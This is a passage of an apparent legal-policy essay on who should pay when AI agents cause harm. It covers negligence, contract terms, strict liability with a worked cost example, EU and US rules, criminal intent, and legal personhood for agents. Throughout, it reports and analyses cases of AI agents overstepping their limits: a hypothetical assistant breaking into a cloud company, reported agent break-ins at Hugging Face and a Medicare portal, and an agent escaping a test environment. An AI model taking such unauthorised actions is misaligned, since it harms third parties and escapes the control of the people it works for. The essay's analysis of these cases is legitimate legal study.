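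The claimants must then prove causation, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened without the breach. This also helps Alice. Even if her instruction was badly worded, the assistant seems to have understood it and gone ahead anyway, so a better one might have changed nothing. The evidence that it understood is its written reasoning, which may not be accurate. Against the provider, the claimants would need to show that better tests or an enforced approval step would have prevented the break-in. This is easier to prove for the approval step, because the assistant would have had to wait. The identity thieves' role makes causation harder to prove, since courts are often unwilling to hold one party responsible for crimes that others freely chose to commit.

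English law has a special rule for cases where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no breach was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant may then only have to show that a party "materially contributed" to the damage. Courts have used this rule in industrial disease and medical negligence cases, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why they could not use it for AI. It would help the people whose data leaked if both the developer and the provider were careless, but not if neither was.

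Finally, the defendants could argue that the cloud company was partly to blame for its own loss. The hypothetical assumes that the company had industry-standard security, so this argument would probably fail. But the group wondered whether companies that know agents use their systems should take precautions against them, such as the tests websites use to keep out automated visitors. If courts come to expect this, the victims of agents will have to spend more to protect themselves or accept lower damages.

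### The type of harm and how it happened

Remoteness is the most uncertain step in Alice's case. The defendant need not have foreseen how the harm came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He won because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, even though the explosion itself was not foreseeable.

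The type of harm can be hard to separate from the manner in which it happens. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid at a factory. The two reacted, and the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The judges accepted that a falling cover might splash someone, but treated the eruption as a different danger, and the worker lost. A splash could also have burned him, so the result depended on how narrowly the court described the harm.

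Alice's case would also depend on how the harm is described. If the harm is "financial loss", the provider could foresee it, because it sold an assistant that handles credit cards. If it is "financial loss to strangers after a break-in at a storage company", the provider has a good defence. The trading agent that steals from other accounts is an easier case, because trading already exposes several people to financial loss, while a booking assistant mostly puts its own user's money at risk. IMDA reports the view that the hack was arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from daily errands.

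That was probably a fair description in May 2026, when the paper came out. It is harder to defend now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the breach, so a provider that releases a similar assistant in 2027 may struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen this. It could still argue that a consumer product is different, because those agents were doing tests or research, sometimes without the usual safeguards. But each published incident makes the next one more foreseeable, so victims have good reason to want disclosure.

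Some of the Singapore group would not let anyone use the defence that a harm was unforeseeable, because they consider it foreseeable that AI systems will act unpredictably. That argument has some force against a company that chose to give its agent a browser and access to private files with no approval step. But it also applies to Alice, whose provider's terms warned her that the assistant might act unexpectedly. If a general warning makes every later harm foreseeable, the least powerful person in the chain would be among the first to lose that defence.

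The choice to give an agent more freedom probably matters mostly to the question of breach, where a court can ask which safeguards were available and what they would have cost. It doesn't make every possible harm a foreseeable type of harm.

The group accepted that the break-in in Alice's case could have happened even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the loss with the cloud company and the people whose data leaked, as it does after other blameless accidents. Defenders of existing law can call this the correct result, but the victims might reply that two companies profited from the activity that led to the break-in.

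### What courts have decided

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, and people tend to cite those decisions as establishing more than they do. The best known is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a small claim from British Columbia. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could apply after buying his ticket, but another page of the website said the airline did not accept applications after travel. In February 2024, the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

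The tribunal held only that a company is liable for careless misinformation that its chatbot gives to a customer. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information but took no action. The relationship between an airline and its passenger also made the duty of care easy to establish, unlike in Alice's case. Still, the decision shows that a claimant with a clear loss and a screenshot may not need to know how the software works.

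*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a decision of Singapore's highest court, concerned contracts that two computer programs made with each other. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials, and this cut it off from outside price data. As a result, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades because they were a mistake, but the rule it relied on required B2C2 to have known about the mistake.

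Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote it. He did not know of the mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have recognised a serious error. The decision is final, but IMDA treats it as an open question whether the majority's approach applies to programs that don't follow fixed rules.

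Examining what an AI agent's builders were thinking would probably work badly, because they rarely have any particular transaction in mind and a court would almost always find nothing relevant. The company could then keep a bargain that any human trader would have recognised as an error. The dissenting approach avoids this, but the group worried that it would make contracts less certain, because the parties could not be sure which deals a court would later find commercially reasonable. That uncertainty seems worth accepting to correct extreme errors like a 250-fold one, but less so for ordinary bad deals.

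In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the supplier of an automated system that employers used to screen job applicants. He said that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of the traditional job of choosing whom to hire to it. In May 2025, the court also let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

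Both were preliminary rulings, and neither decided whether the software had discriminated. "Agent" here has its old legal meaning and refers to Workday, a company that people can sue, not the software, so the case doesn't solve the problem with the law of agency. It does suggest that a supplier that takes over a customer's decisions may also take on some of the customer's legal duties, at least under American employment law.

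The appeal ruling in *Amazon v Perplexity* is the one most directly about agents. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not authorise this on its website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

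On 4 August a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted that order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user's browser communicated with Amazon. They concluded that, on the facts before them, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. They also wanted to avoid interpreting the law in a way that could make ordinary users criminals for having an AI help them shop.

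The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and it added in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms for users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but thinks Perplexity might still be at risk.

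Amazon asked the full court to reconsider on 18 August, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court turned down Amazon's latest attempt and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

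An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that a company could make the customer the legal actor by designing its agent so that every request comes from the customer's computer. Ropes & Gray advises developers that such designs carry less risk under this statute. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what the provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the actor once its role passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

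The other consequence is that, in a case like Alice's, a statute that requires intentional access might apply to nobody, even though most people would call what her assistant did hacking. If an American court followed the same reasoning, the assistant could not have "accessed" the cloud company's servers, because it is not a person. Alice might have, but she was asleep and did not intend to. The cloud company would again have to rely on negligence or contract.

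### Moving the risk by contract

In the Singapore group's example, the terms for Alice's assistant say that users remain responsible for the actions of the assistant, "which may sometimes take unexpected actions". OpenAI's actual consumer terms of December 2024 generally limited its liability to 100 dollars or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. They also included an indemnity, which required business users to cover OpenAI's costs if other people made claims arising from the business's use of the service.

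Each company in the chain has a reason to pass the risk to the next. A&O Shearman describes application developers as the "squeezed middle", because their suppliers may refuse liability that the developers cannot fully pass on to customers. The model developer supplying them usually has more bargaining power. A consumer can't pass the risk to anyone and generally has to accept the terms or go without.

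In both Britain and Singapore, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses only if the term is reasonable. IMDA reports that some of the group also wanted to stop companies from escaping responsibility for a bad outcome just by saying beforehand that it was possible. That seems right where the company could have prevented the outcome.

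Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it, a rule known as privity. The people whose documents leaked had no contract with Alice's provider, so its disclaimer does not defeat their claim. The term that makes Alice "responsible" also does not give them a claim against her if she was not careless. That term affects only what she and the provider can demand of each other.

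Contracts can still affect strangers indirectly. A clear disclaimer may lead a court to decide that the provider took on only a narrow duty of care, or none. An indemnity can determine who pays in the end. If a stranger won damages from a model developer, the developer might recover the money from a small business that used the model. The stranger is paid either way, unless the small business was the only party worth suing and has gone bankrupt.

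Privity also explains Amazon's current difficulty with other companies' agents. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told shoppers that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that its customers have agreed to those conditions (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon would presumably prefer to hold Meta to them, but it can most easily accuse its own customers of breaking them.

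Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray describes the case of hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important appeal ruling under the anti-hacking statute, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on the conduct. The contract claim worked because hiQ had itself agreed to LinkedIn's terms.

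### Proof, cost and bargaining power

Even supporters of existing law concede that a good claim can be very hard to bring. The developer has the training records, the provider has the settings and logs, and the victim may have only a bank statement. Obtaining the companies' records through a lawsuit takes time, and the companies may object that the records contain trade secrets. The victim would then have to pay experts to interpret them. Somebody who has lost a few hundred dollars to identity theft is unlikely to sue a large AI company, even with a strong claim.

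The UKJT replies that the difficulties of proving causation are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields, as Mishcon de Reya quotes it. Patients sue over complicated operations performed while they were unconscious, and workers sue several former employers over diseases that took decades to develop. Courts have adapted their rules for such claimants, for example through the material contribution rule. Some members of IMDA's group disagreed, partly because the companies know much more than the victim does.

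The reply seems persuasive in principle but less so in practice. An injured patient generally knows which hospital to sue, while someone harmed by an agent may face several companies that blame one another. Even if the medical comparison holds, people harmed by agents may struggle to get compensation, because medical claims tend to be slow and expensive, and small ones often go nowhere.

Moffatt's success shows that cheap procedures can help. A small claims tribunal was enough because he had a simple complaint and only one company to sue. The Singapore group discussed faster and simpler procedures for consumers' disputes about AI, and duties to keep records. It also considered presumptions that could require a company to prove it had been careful once a victim had shown that its agent caused the harm. Defenders of negligence law could accept all of these and still hold that liability depends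 on fault. But legislators would probably have to introduce most of them, so victims would no longer be relying on existing law alone.

Bargaining power would remain a problem under any liability rule, because stronger companies can use contracts to shift costs to weaker ones. The group suggested that providers should at least explain an agent's limits in language users understand, and should not advertise it as reliable while disclaiming responsibility for its errors. This would help people deciding whether to buy an agent, but not strangers whose data the agent leaks.

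Defenders of the common law expect judges to resolve the open questions one case at a time. That requires someone to sue and not settle before judgment. Hugging Face has better evidence than most victims will have, but it does not plan to sue. Without a lawsuit, no court will use the best-documented case of 2026 to decide how much care a company owes to the people its agents might harm.

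## The claim that companies need heavier liability

Supporters of strict liability want companies to pay for harm their AI agents cause, even if nobody at the company was careless. Other proposals would still require fault but make it easier to prove, or attach criminal penalties to it. Politicians tend to treat these proposals as the same, although each would help different people.

The company controls the risk, since it chooses the agent's training, tests or permissions, while a stranger whose data leaks can do almost nothing. The company also profits from the agent and holds the evidence. These reasons don't all support the same rule. If the only problem is that companies hold the evidence, a court could order them to hand it over. Control is a better reason for strict liability. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally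 put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI agents, that is seldom the victim.

The common law already has a rule of this kind. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. IMDA reports that some members of the Singapore group saw a useful analogy with the unexpected behaviour of agents, while others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things. The analogy suits an agent that breaks out of a test environment better than one that miscounts a tenant's income. English courts have since limited the rule to foreseeable types of harm, so applying it to agents would again raise the question of foreseeability, one of the hardest in Alice's case.

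### When care pays for itself

In an invented example, a company runs an agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing strangers a loss of 10 million. Better testing and monitoring would cost 100,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. That would prevent 150,000 a year in expected harm (1.5% of 10 million), which is more than it would cost. Whether the company spends the money depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

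| Rule | Expected payout without care | Expected payout with care | Saving from care | Does care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, which victims can prove 30% of the time | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | No |
| Strict liability, with recovery 90% of the time | 180,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 | Yes |
| The same, but the company can pay only 4 million | 72,000 | 18,000 | 54,000 | No |

Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so taking care saves it the entire expected payout. Victims can prove carelessness only 30% of the time, so that payout is 2% × 10 million × 30%, or 60,000. This is less than care costs, so the company is better off skipping it. Under strict liability, a careful company still pays for the accidents that happen, but victims have less to prove. Taking care then saves 135,000, more than it costs, so the company does it.

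This result depends on the gap between 30% and 90%, and nobody seems to have measured either rate for AI agents. With the other figures unchanged, taking care saves the company money under negligence if victims can prove carelessness more than half the time, and under strict liability if they recover damages more than two-thirds of the time. At equal rates, negligence gives the stronger incentive, because a careful company owes nothing. Anyone who thinks courts could make carelessness much easier to prove therefore has a good reason to try that first.

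Better proof would leave another problem, which the economist Steven Shavell described in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A careful company that owes nothing for its remaining accidents has no reason to consider doing less of the risky activity. Suppose an agent earns 120,000 a year before the cost of care, and courts catch every careless company. The company takes care and keeps 20,000 after paying for it, but still exposes strangers to an expected loss of 50,000. If the company had to cover most of that loss, it would stop running the agent. This matters more for agents than for most products because a company can easily start thousands more of them.

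### Companies that cannot pay

The last row of the table shows what Shavell later called the "judgment proof" problem. A company with 4 million cannot lose more than 4 million, so it ignores the rest of the harm. In this example, taking care is worthwhile only if the company can pay at least about 7.4 million. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model may be worth far less than the damage the agent can do.

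Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to take care. If the company must insure itself for the full 10 million and the insurer can see whether it takes care, the premium would be about 180,000 without care and 45,000 with it, plus the insurer's own costs. Care then saves the company 135,000 again. An insurer that can't tell the difference would charge the same premium either way, and the company would have no financial reason to be careful. If the company had to insure itself for only 5 million, the saving would fall to 67,500, which is too little to restore the incentive.

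Keith reports that experts at the October panel where Aaron Rieke spoke warned that AI risks would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities. The shared vulnerabilities are probably the worse problem, because a flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of deployers in the same week, whereas a fire insurer can rely on most houses not burning at once. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers wanted regulators' permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

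The panel also discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers total around $16 billion. Liability ends there, and Congress decides how to handle further losses. After a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not need to prove carelessness.

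An AI version of the American nuclear insurance scheme might require each leading developer to insure itself and to contribute after another developer's accident, giving each a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But the United States has more than 90 reactors, all in known places and under a single safety regulator. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so losses would be spread much less widely, and several of the companies might have the same flaw.

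The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another approach for catastrophes that nobody could insure in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra, punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, so the company would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face break-in might have been a candidate for such damages, but this approach also requires somebody to sue.

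### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than most places towards strict liability for software. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that customers use online, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The company that builds an agent is liable as its manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. An organisation that only uses the agent is not liable under the directive unless it substantially modifies it.

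The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. Matthias' lift manufacturer would find it hard to avoid paying by arguing that nobody could have predicted the error.

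A harmful decision doesn't automatically prove a defect, though. An agent that makes one dangerous mistake in a million tasks may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. To decide that, a court would probably have to ask about tests and safeguards, much as it would in a negligence case.

The directive helps claimants more clearly with evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of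 these presumptions.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This gives them some protection against novel failures, though a developer's own worrying test results would undermine it. Manufacturers can't use their terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. They may owe less if that person was careless, but not merely because a third party also contributed to the harm.

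It covers a much narrower range of losses. Only people can claim, not companies or public bodies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and destroyed or corrupted personal data. Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't qualify.

The passer-by hit by a load after an agent gave wrong instructions might therefore have a good claim against the agent's manufacturer. In Alice's case, neither the cloud company nor the people who lost money to identity thieves could claim. Hugging Face and Services Australia could not claim either. The tenant whose housing benefit stopped could claim only if the episode had made her ill. So the European rules relax the standard of fault mostly for harms that AI agents doing office work rarely cause.

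The directive depends on national laws, which member states had to have in place by 9 December. Member states have little room to depart from the directive, although in some circumstances they can exclude the defence based on the state of knowledge. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its product liability act and drop the act's cap of 85 million euros on claims for personal injury. Claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older laws, written before software was obviously a product.

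A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to claim for some of the losses left uncovered. It still required fault, but would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. Claims for discrimination or purely financial loss therefore still depend mostly on the national laws of the 27 member states.

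### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In the United States, attention has shifted to hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.

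Recklessness normally means that a person was aware of a serious risk and took it anyway, so it is odd to apply the word to an AI agent. Hawley's earlier outline, which MeriTalk reported on the day of the Senate hearing, made more sense because it would make users liable when they deploy agents recklessly. If the final text leaves the point unclear, courts will have to decide whose recklessness counts.

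Knowledge would be easy to prove against a developer such as OpenAI, because its agents were taking a hacking test at the time. The argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Requiring knowledge could discourage other developers from testing for hacking, but the words "had reason to know" should limit that. A small firm that buys a finished agent would have a much better defence.

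A developer with reasonable safeguards would pay nothing under this bill, although Senator Josh Hawley describes his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill is a fault-based law with heavier penalties, and a victim would still have to prove most of what makes negligence claims difficult. The AI LEAD Act, a separate bill that Hawley sponsors with Senator Dick Durbin, is a better comparison with strict liability. It would class AI systems as products and so allow product liability claims, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

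The penalties in the October bill would build on the existing hacking law, which already allows up to five years in prison for breaking into a computer and recklessly damaging it. Hawley said his plan would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop an operator or developer from committing hacking offences.

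Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to. It was still only a proposal when the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) on 9 November. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in RedState, doubts that any such bill will move before the current Congress ends. That seems right, since a bill that has not passed by early January has to start again, and President Trump opposes more regulation of AI.

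Other proposals would help victims more directly. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. At the Senate hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. LaCasse reports that Ohm would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with such an attack.

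California has already taken a smaller step. Its law AB 316 bars developers and users of AI from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Forkast's *what is agent compliance*. The law doesn't create a new ground for suing, so a victim still needs an existing one, such as negligence.

### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused person was thinking, which is a problem when an agent breaks into a computer unprompted. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did the same thing would be committing a crime, but an agent may simply be pursuing its goal by methods beyond its authority. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, because legislators wrote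 that standard for human perpetrators.

American companies can commit crimes, but generally through an employee who had the necessary state of mind while doing the company's work. Different employees' knowledge can sometimes be combined, as in 1987, when a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals and held that the jury could add together what its employees knew. That approach would suit a company like OpenAI, where the warning signs were spread across different teams. But courts have been less willing to combine several people's innocent intentions into a criminal one, and employees who each merely wanted a good test did not together plan to hack Hugging Face.

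The gap widens when an agent works through people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines that a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent then commits a crime by hiring people online to do separate parts of it. Those people may not know what they are contributing to. The user didn't want a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the agent can't legally have a guilty mind.

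Krook finds a precedent for part of this in the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested at Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. When he told his Replika chatbot about the plan, it called the idea "very wise". A person who encouraged him this way could probably have been convicted as an accessory. The court did not consider the liability of the company behind the chatbot.

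Krook proposes offences that don't depend on intention. Users could be guilty if they took commonly known risks, and developers if they failed in their corporate governance or caused serious public harm. Users who deliberately bypass safeguards would still commit an offence based on intention. He considers punishing the agent itself but finds this impractical.

English law already has similar offences. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In the United States, John Park, president of a supermarket chain, was convicted and fined $250 because of rats in a company warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975 because he had the authority to fix the problem, even though he had delegated the cleaning.

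The size of that fine matters because it seems acceptable to punish a company or its president modestly for failing to control a known danger, without asking what anybody intended. But sending an executive to prison should require proof that they knew of the danger and disregarded it. Participants in the October panel similarly warned against assuming that the developer had criminal intent just because an agent broke the law. Murphy's threat of prison is most defensible if prosecutors use it against executives who ignored specific warnings.

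### Who would pay, and for how much

The main worry in Singapore was what IMDA calls "unscoped liability and moral hazards". A company could owe money for everything its general-purpose agent does anywhere, including harm caused by a chain of other people's decisions. Insurers dislike such risks. One response is to cap liability, as the European Parliament proposed in 2020. Its plan would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to carry insurance, with limits of 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for damage to property and some economic losses. The Commission did not adopt it.

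A cap on liability weakens a company's incentive to take care in the same way that being unable to pay damages does. If the company in the worked example never had to pay more than 1 million, taking care would save it only 13,500. The cap therefore has to be high enough to motivate care, or the law has to require the precautions that companies would otherwise skip, as it does for nuclear plants.

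Another response is to limit strict liability to high-risk uses, but an agent can take risky actions even when its task is low-risk. OpenAI's agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for instance, was only researching medical spending. Defining risk by what an agent can access and do, such as running code on the open internet without approval, would probably work better. Companies could then avoid strict liability by restricting the agent, which is the behaviour the law is meant to encourage.

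Moral hazard arises when people take less care because someone else will pay. If developers covered every loss, a deployer might hand an agent the passwords to its whole system. Courts could reduce compensation for a deployer that was careless with its own property. For harm to strangers, IMDA mentions a scheme in which one party compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from others who were at fault. This leaves the dispute over who did what to the companies instead of the victim. But one major AI provider's new terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Unless the law also limits such terms, developers may pass the cost of heavier liability on to their customers.

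Strict liability also makes both careful and careless companies pay when an accident happens. In the worked example, the careful company still expects to pay 45,000 a year, though this is a quarter of what the careless one would pay. If the careful company paid nothing, the strangers would bear that loss despite having even less to do with causing it. The complaint that this is unfair to careful companies is therefore more persuasive about blame than about money. A court that orders a careful company to pay shouldn't imply that it did wrong.

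RedState objects that strict rules would discourage AI development during a race with China, and compares them to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars for a getaway. Like the remark about tools by the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, the comparison fits poorly when an agent breaks into a system unprompted, because no one directed the agent to do it, whereas the robbers chose how to use the car.

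Heavier liability could have a chilling effect. In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects drove several companies out of making childhood vaccines in the United States. Vaccines protect many people who never pay for them, so companies that faced the full cost of injuries but earned only part of the benefit produced too few. In 1986, Congress moved most such claims to a fund that pays without proof of fault and is financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund for AI agents would keep small companies in the market and pay victims quickly. But a flat levy per agent would not reward care, and it is harder to argue that a shopping assistant benefits strangers as a vaccine does. If a company can afford to enter the market only because other people bear the cost of its accidents, those people are subsidizing it.

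Heavier liability could also lead companies to pay more victims while explaining fewer incidents. A negligence trial has to examine what employees knew and why they went ahead. Under strict liability, the company's insurer could pay the victim within weeks, and nobody would need to ask about the on-call staff who let a test continue. That would be good for a victim who needs the money but bad for everyone else exposed to the same agent. A law could require a public incident report as a condition of insurance cover, so that incidents are still explained when the insurer settles quickly.

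## The claim that AI systems should have a legal status of their own

Rules that hold a company or supervisor responsible for an AI agent work only if someone can find that company or supervisor. Some scholars worry about agents for which nobody can. They want the law to treat certain agents as persons, so that a court could order the agent itself to pay or to stop.

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties of its own. Legislators can give a legal person some rights and duties without others. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue and commit crimes, but it can't vote or marry. In the United States it can spend money on election campaigns, but it can't refuse to hand over documents on the grounds that they would incriminate it. Legal personhood doesn't always include limited liability either. A Scottish partnership is a legal person, but its partners must pay its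 debts if it can't, whereas a company's shareholders usually lose only what they invested. An AI agent could therefore have a few of these rights and duties without the rest.

### Electronic persons

The best-known attempt was the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose new liability rules. Members adopted it by 451 votes to 138. They feared that the traditional rules would not identify who should compensate the victim when a robot made its own decisions.

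Legal status was the last of six options the resolution asked the Commission to study. The others concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who paid into a fund, and a public register. Under the legal status option, the most sophisticated robots might "in the long run" become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament accepted that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible. Its suggested definition of a smart robot also required at least a minor physical form, so a software-only agent, like the one reviewing housing benefit claims, would not have qualified.

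In an open letter in April 2018, more than 150 experts asked the European Commission to reject the idea, calling it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", according to Euronews (2018). RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by one of the signatories, reports that 257 people had signed by June. It also doubts that the EU had the power to create such a status, and asks how anyone would decide that a robot was autonomous when people had built it.

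The letter argued that robots with the status of human beings would acquire rights that conflict with human rights. This seems to be its weakest argument, since Parliament had asked for a way to pay for damage. The signatories also rejected the company as a model because people represent and direct a company, as UP' Magazine reports. Their most practical objection was that the new status would let manufacturers escape responsibility, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018).

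The Commission's expert group on liability also rejected the proposal in November 2019. An academic assessment, *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticises this "radical exclusion of electronic personhood", but the group had a good argument. If the law made a driverless car liable for its own accidents and the car had too little money, victims would pursue whoever profited from it. If somebody had given the car enough money or insurance to pay in full, its legal personhood would be only a formality.

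The European Parliament then changed its mind. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) calls legal personality for AI unnecessary, because the harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system, and proposes making operators liable instead. Parliament adopted this second resolution by 626 votes to 25, a much larger majority than the first.

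### An agent that nobody owns

The expert group and Parliament both assumed that nearly every AI system has someone behind it. Leibo and colleagues revived the case for personhood in 2025 by questioning that assumption. They work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company might benefit if liability moved from developers to agents, but their argument mostly concerns agents with no identifiable company behind them.

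Their agent that pays for its own servers and outlives its owner is one example. In other cases, the owner hides behind anonymous shell companies, or volunteers around the world wrote the code and no single person runs the agent. They argue that a law requiring every agent to have a responsible owner or guardian would not help in these cases, because the owner or guardian is missing.

Proponents of legal status for AI systems take maritime law as their model. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is a foreign firm that nobody can reach, so maritime law lets the victim bring a claim against the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner doesn't appear, sell it to pay the claim. The ship doesn't have to be conscious for the law to treat it this way. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

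This shows that courts need something they can seize, but not that it has to be a legal person. English courts still arrest ships, even though the House of Lords decided in 1997 that a claim against a ship is in substance a claim against its owners. The example of the dead owner is also weaker than it looks, because an agent and its earnings would normally pass to the heirs, or to the state if there were none, and a victim could claim against the estate. In practice, though, the heirs may not know the agent exists.

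A more persuasive example is an agent that people want to keep. Suppose many businesses trust a particular AI to settle their disputes, and it carries on working after its owner has gone. Shutting it down would disrupt all of them. But the agent could start doing damage if it or its surroundings change. Leibo and colleagues think a legal status would give the authorities a way to intervene.

### What the agent would need to pay a claim

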